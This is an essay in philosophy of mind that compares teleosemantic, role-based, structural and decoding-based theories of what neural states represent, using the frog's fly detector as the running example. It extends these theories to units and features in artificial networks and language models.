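Ruth Millikan derives a state's content from what had to be true for the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers, to succeed. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. In the frog, one consumer is the system that catches prey. Snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the firing means food, and firing at a pellet is a mistake. The account doesn't require the cell to be reliable, only that specks were food often enough for snapping to benefit the frogs. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly derives the content of monkeys' alarm calls from the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to them.

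Critics object that this content goes too far beyond what the frog can detect. Snapping also required oxygen, and it helped only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby. Millikan can exclude oxygen because she counts only conditions that normally vary with the state. Disease and crows are harder to exclude because they are not constant background conditions.

Paul Pietroski illustrated the objection with imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state means roughly "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and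 would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", since nobody can see that something is nutritious.

Karen Neander ties a state's content to the system that produces that state. Evolution can select a visual system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, but not to their nutritional value, so the firing means something small, dark and moving. Light reflected from the speck also causes the firing, but Neander excludes it because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the speck, not the other way round. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* describes how she reaches the same conclusion about toads. She argues that perceptual states must normally be causally sensitive to what they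 represent, and that the brain must extract visual content from the retina's signals.

On this reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. The account still allows for mistakes, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. But Neander's account covers only perception, so it does not explain how an animal could get from perception to a concept such as "tomorrow", which refers to something that has never caused a thought.

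A review of Neander's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the two candidate contents of the frog detector's signal as "This is food" and "This is a small dark moving thing". Evolutionary history does not decide between them. The detector responded to specks, which helped frogs catch them, which fed the frogs, and each step contributed to the detector's survival. None of these steps is a side effect, unlike the heart's thumping noise, which biologists can exclude when they say that hearts evolved to pump blood. Nicholas Agar combines the two contents into "small, dark, moving food". David Papineau and Daniel Dennett accept that such a simple animal's states may have no more definite content. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has found a convincing solution.

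Neander and Millikan may disagree partly about what the label should explain. Neander's label helps explain how the frog's visual system picks out its targets, while Millikan's helps explain why snapping at those targets kept frogs alive.

The same choice arises for artificial networks if training can give a unit a function, as evolution does for a cell. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the relevant functions can come from processes other than biological evolution. For the language-model feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, Neander's approach suggests the content "this text is about business competition", because that is what the feature responds to. Millikan's suggests "a word about war is likely to come next", because that had to be true for the feature to improve the model's predictions. Here, the choice between "moving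 speck" and "food" becomes a choice between describing what triggers the feature and describing its effects.

The two approaches can also agree. Training made the convexity units in the shape-from-shading network respond to shading as a means of responding to the surface that produced it, and their effect on the outputs was helpful only when the surface had the shape they signalled. On either approach, a unit that signals bumps misrepresents the surface when it activates on a hollow lit from below. The outgoing weights alone don't determine whether that activation is an error, but the history of training does.

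### Roles and holism

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed another approach, the role account, in the 1970s and 1980s. On this account, a state's content depends on its whole pattern of causes and effects, including how it combines with other states. Harman allows this pattern to include things in the outside world, while Block separates a state's role inside the head from its relation to the world.

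In a person, "fly" and "food" have different roles, because someone can recognise a fly, believe it isn't food, and leave it alone. If a frog has no other states that could distinguish the two, the neuron's firing has a single role, something like "snap at this", and neither English word describes it exactly.

The main difficulty with role accounts is holism, the view that the content of each state depends on the content of all the others. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) describes two people who agree about Nebraska except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. If every belief affects a concept's content, they have different concepts of Nebraska. No two people would then share any concept. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) reports that Fodor and Lepore think this would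 make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible. Artificial networks raise the same problem. One more training step may slightly change most of a network's weights, and if every connection affects content, that step changes what every unit means.

One reply is to count only some connections as part of the meaning. But this requires separating what is true of flies by definition from what an animal or person merely believes about them. Many philosophers doubt that such a distinction exists, and nothing in a network's weights marks one. Another reply is to require only that contents be similar, not identical, so that a small change elsewhere makes only a small difference to a unit's content.

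Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity is enough to fix content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it can be very similar to one without, but an animal has to perceive the difference. Any two things are similar in some respect, and explaining what an animal does may depend on which respect it is.

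### Do the axes need a meaning first?

Paul Churchland proposed a way to make similarity of content precise. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which one can treat as a position in a space with one axis for each unit. In Churchland's view, nearby positions have similar contents. He illustrated this with a space of faces that had three axes for facial properties, and thought a realistic one would need at least twenty axes.

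Fodor and Lepore reply that a position has content only if the axes already do. Suppose three people have noses 3, 3.2 and 5 centimetres wide and weigh 50, 90 and 52 kilograms. The first face is close to the second on an axis for nose width, and close to the third on an axis for weight. Someone who knows only that two faces lie near each other along some axis does not know how they resemble each other.

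Churchland's account still has to explain what gives an axis its content. If the answer is its position in some further space, the same question arises for the axes of that space. Churchland could say instead that an axis represents redness because red things cause activity along it. But Fodor and Lepore see no reason why a causal relation to dogs could not then give a representation of dogs its content directly. Positions in a space would then no longer fix content.

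Laakso and Cottrell answered an earlier version of this argument with a measurement. They agree that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to the others, but argue that we can tell whether two networks have the same relations by comparing the distances between points, without interpreting the axes. Suppose a network with two hidden units represents a fly, a worm and a leaf at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances are 3 between fly and worm, 4 between fly and leaf, and 5 between worm and leaf. A second network, with three hidden units, represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), so the distances are 6, 8 and 10. The two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, even though the networks have different numbers of axes, and we can calculate it without knowing what any unit stands for.

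Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They described the samples in four formats, as if to four species with different senses, and trained five networks on each. Networks with the same format had correlations above 0.87, and networks with three of the formats had correlations above 0.8 with one another. Those three formats were already fairly similar, however, and two of them were almost perfectly correlated before any training. The fourth format gave little more than each sample's position in a list sorted by colour. In a second experiment, networks trained on a version of it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those trained on the light measurements, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. The number of hidden units made little difference, as networks with three to ten hidden units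 had an average correlation of 0.93 if they used the same format.

Churchland took this as a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question. The axes in these experiments are units, and the distances show that two networks are in similar states, but a further argument is needed to show that the states also have similar contents. The method also uses outside knowledge, because Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the stimulus that produced it. Theiss and colleagues showed with modified networks that doing the same task doesn't guarantee similar distances.

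Still, the measurement answers part of the original challenge. Fodor and Lepore had argued that two spaces could be the same only if their axes had the same meaning, but the distances between points can match even when the axes differ in meaning.

Fodor and Lepore add that the function of a pattern of activity in a small group of units depends on what else those units are connected to. For example, a pattern across a few nerve cells might have the function of making an animal flee. If those cells were placed in a larger brain with all the connections among them intact, the pattern may no longer have that function, or any function.

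### Resemblance to the world

Laakso and Cottrell compared one network with another, whereas structural accounts of content compare the relations inside a system with relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Townsend (2023) describes this as a systematic correspondence between the relations among representations and the organisation of what they represent, and extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to test several such accounts on neural networks.

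The frog's visual system has a clear example of a matching structure. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres lie in no particular order along the optic nerve but end in the tectum, a visual area of the brain, as an orderly map of the retina. Fibres that end side by side in the tectum come from neighbouring parts of the retina and so respond to neighbouring places in front of the frog. On a structural account, a cell's position in this map determines part of what its firing represents, which is the location of the thing the frog sees.

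The map is less useful for determining what the thing is. If a fly, an item of food and a moving speck are in the same place, they have the same spatial relations to everything else, so the map fits all three readings. This is a mild form of Newman's objection to Russell that a structure by itself matches too many things. The usual remedy is to count only the resemblances that the system uses or that evolution adapted it to use. The frog plausibly uses the map to aim its tongue. But the map then represents where food is if Millikan is right, or where a speck is if Neander is right, so the structural account faces the same dispute.

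Millikan sometimes presents her theory as a structural one, in which states map onto conditions in the world according to a rule. Accounts based on structure and accounts based on use can therefore be compatible, and some philosophers rely on structure to explain how a system represents many related things and on functions to explain which things it represents.

### What an observer can decode

In 2019 several critics argued that neuroscientists often attribute content to brain activity based on what they themselves can learn from it. Romain Brette objected to the common claim that cells "encode" properties of a stimulus. He argued that such a code is usually a correlation that holds under the conditions of an experiment, and that the rest of the brain may lack the information about those conditions needed to read it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticised the assumption that decoding information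 from brain activity with a classifier is good evidence that the activity represents that information.

An experimenter can infer things from a neuron's activity that the animal itself may not be able to, as the frog's convexity detector shows. The detector keeps firing after a dark object stops inside its field, but a tenth of a second of general darkness silences it for good. An experimenter who has left a black disc in the field and finds the detector silent can infer that the lights went out for a moment. That inference depends on knowing that the disc is still there, so the frog can't make it from the silence unless it has some other way of knowing this.

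Even a simple decoder can pick up differences that don't affect later cells. Suppose two cells produce the activity (3, 1) for one stimulus and (1, 3) for another. A classifier can separate these patterns, but a later cell with weights of 1 and 1 receives a total of 4 from both, so its input is the same for either stimulus. A cell with weights of 1 and −1 receives 2 from the first pattern and −2 from the second. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make a similar point about whole brain areas. Two groups of stimuli can be separable in many different arrangements of activity, and the arrangement affects what the area can compute, so a successful classifier leaves much of the representation undescribed.

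In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell concludes that a pattern represents something only if later cells can distinguish it from other patterns, and that their connections determine which patterns they can distinguish. The same pattern can therefore mean different things to different receiving cells, and its meaning can change over time. For example, an animal that has learned to approach when it hears a tone can later learn to avoid the tone, and another part of the brain then interprets the same signals from the auditory cortex differently. Aliya Rumana, a philosopher who took part in the same exchange, thinks the criticism of current practice goes too far. She argues that researchers mostly find out what makes a cell respond by varying the animal's task, and that they need to find the relevant cells before they can study how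 later ones read them.

Mitchell also says that the meaning of a pattern is its causal effects in the system. Taken alone, this would not allow for error, because the firing caused by a pellet has the same effects as the firing caused by a fly until the frog closes its mouth. Mitchell adds that an organism's history and its species' evolution ground the meaning. This would allow for error, but it brings back the question of which part of that history counts.

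### Tests for artificial networks

Researchers can inspect an artificial network more easily than a brain, and Harding tried to turn the philosophical requirements for representation into three conditions they could check: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Most of Harding's paper develops tests based on probing classifiers and other interpretability techniques. A successful probe supports only the information condition, so the criticism of decoding in neuroscience also applies to language models.

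Harding's conditions are relative to a task. If a model's activations carry information about verbs and the model uses that information to judge grammar, then by these conditions the activations represent verbs for that task. Whether they also represent verbs when the model translates a sentence is a separate question. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it much less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does across tasks. But the restriction suits the evidence, because an ablation shows only that the model used the unit on the examples tested.

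Neither version determines whether the feature represents "business competition" or "a war word is next", since it carries information about both and the model may use it either way. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) sets that problem aside. It provides a formal scheme for assigning properties to positions in a vector and objects to whole vectors once someone has specified the interpretation, but leaves it to a theory of representation to explain why an assignment is correct. It also endorses the philosopher Kieval's recent warning that the success of "representation learning", the engineers' name for training networks to find useful features, does not show that the features represent anything in the philosophical sense.

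### A unit on its own

Suppose someone removed the frog's cell and kept it alive in a dish, where an electrode could still make it fire. On all of these accounts, the cell's own properties would not determine whether its firing meant "fly", "food" or "speck". To settle that, Neander would need to know what the visual system evolved to respond to, and Millikan what the frog's prey-catching system needed in order to succeed. A role theorist would need to know the cell's causes and effects, and a structural theorist its relations to other cells.

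The accounts also differ on how soon a change in a cell's surroundings changes its content. If a sweet-sensing cell's function is to signal sugar, its response to spiradoline is a mistake on both Neander's and Millikan's accounts, because adding a receptor in the laboratory doesn't change what earlier cells evolved to do. On a role account, the new receptor has already changed the cell's role, and so perhaps its meaning. The rewired ferrets are harder to classify on the historical accounts, because evolution gave their auditory cortex one function and development may have given it another.

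The deepest disagreement is over whether the present state of a whole network could ever be enough to fix a unit's content. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself formed by chance. Swampman would talk and act just as Davidson did, but would have no evolutionary or personal history. If content depends on history, Swampman's brain states are not about anything, which many people find hard to believe. Defenders of historical accounts reply that a thing can appear to have a function it lacks. Dretske imagined a chance duplicate of his old car whose fuel gauge did not move with the level in the tank. He argued that it would be wrong to call the gauge broken, because nobody had designed it to measure fuel.

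The equivalent of Swampman for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of GPT-2. Every activation, ablation and steering experiment would give the same result on it as on the trained model. On a role account that considers only what happens inside the network, its units would have the same contents as GPT-2's. On Millikan's and Neander's accounts, its units would have no content, and no test on the network could reveal this difference because it would depend on how the weights came about.
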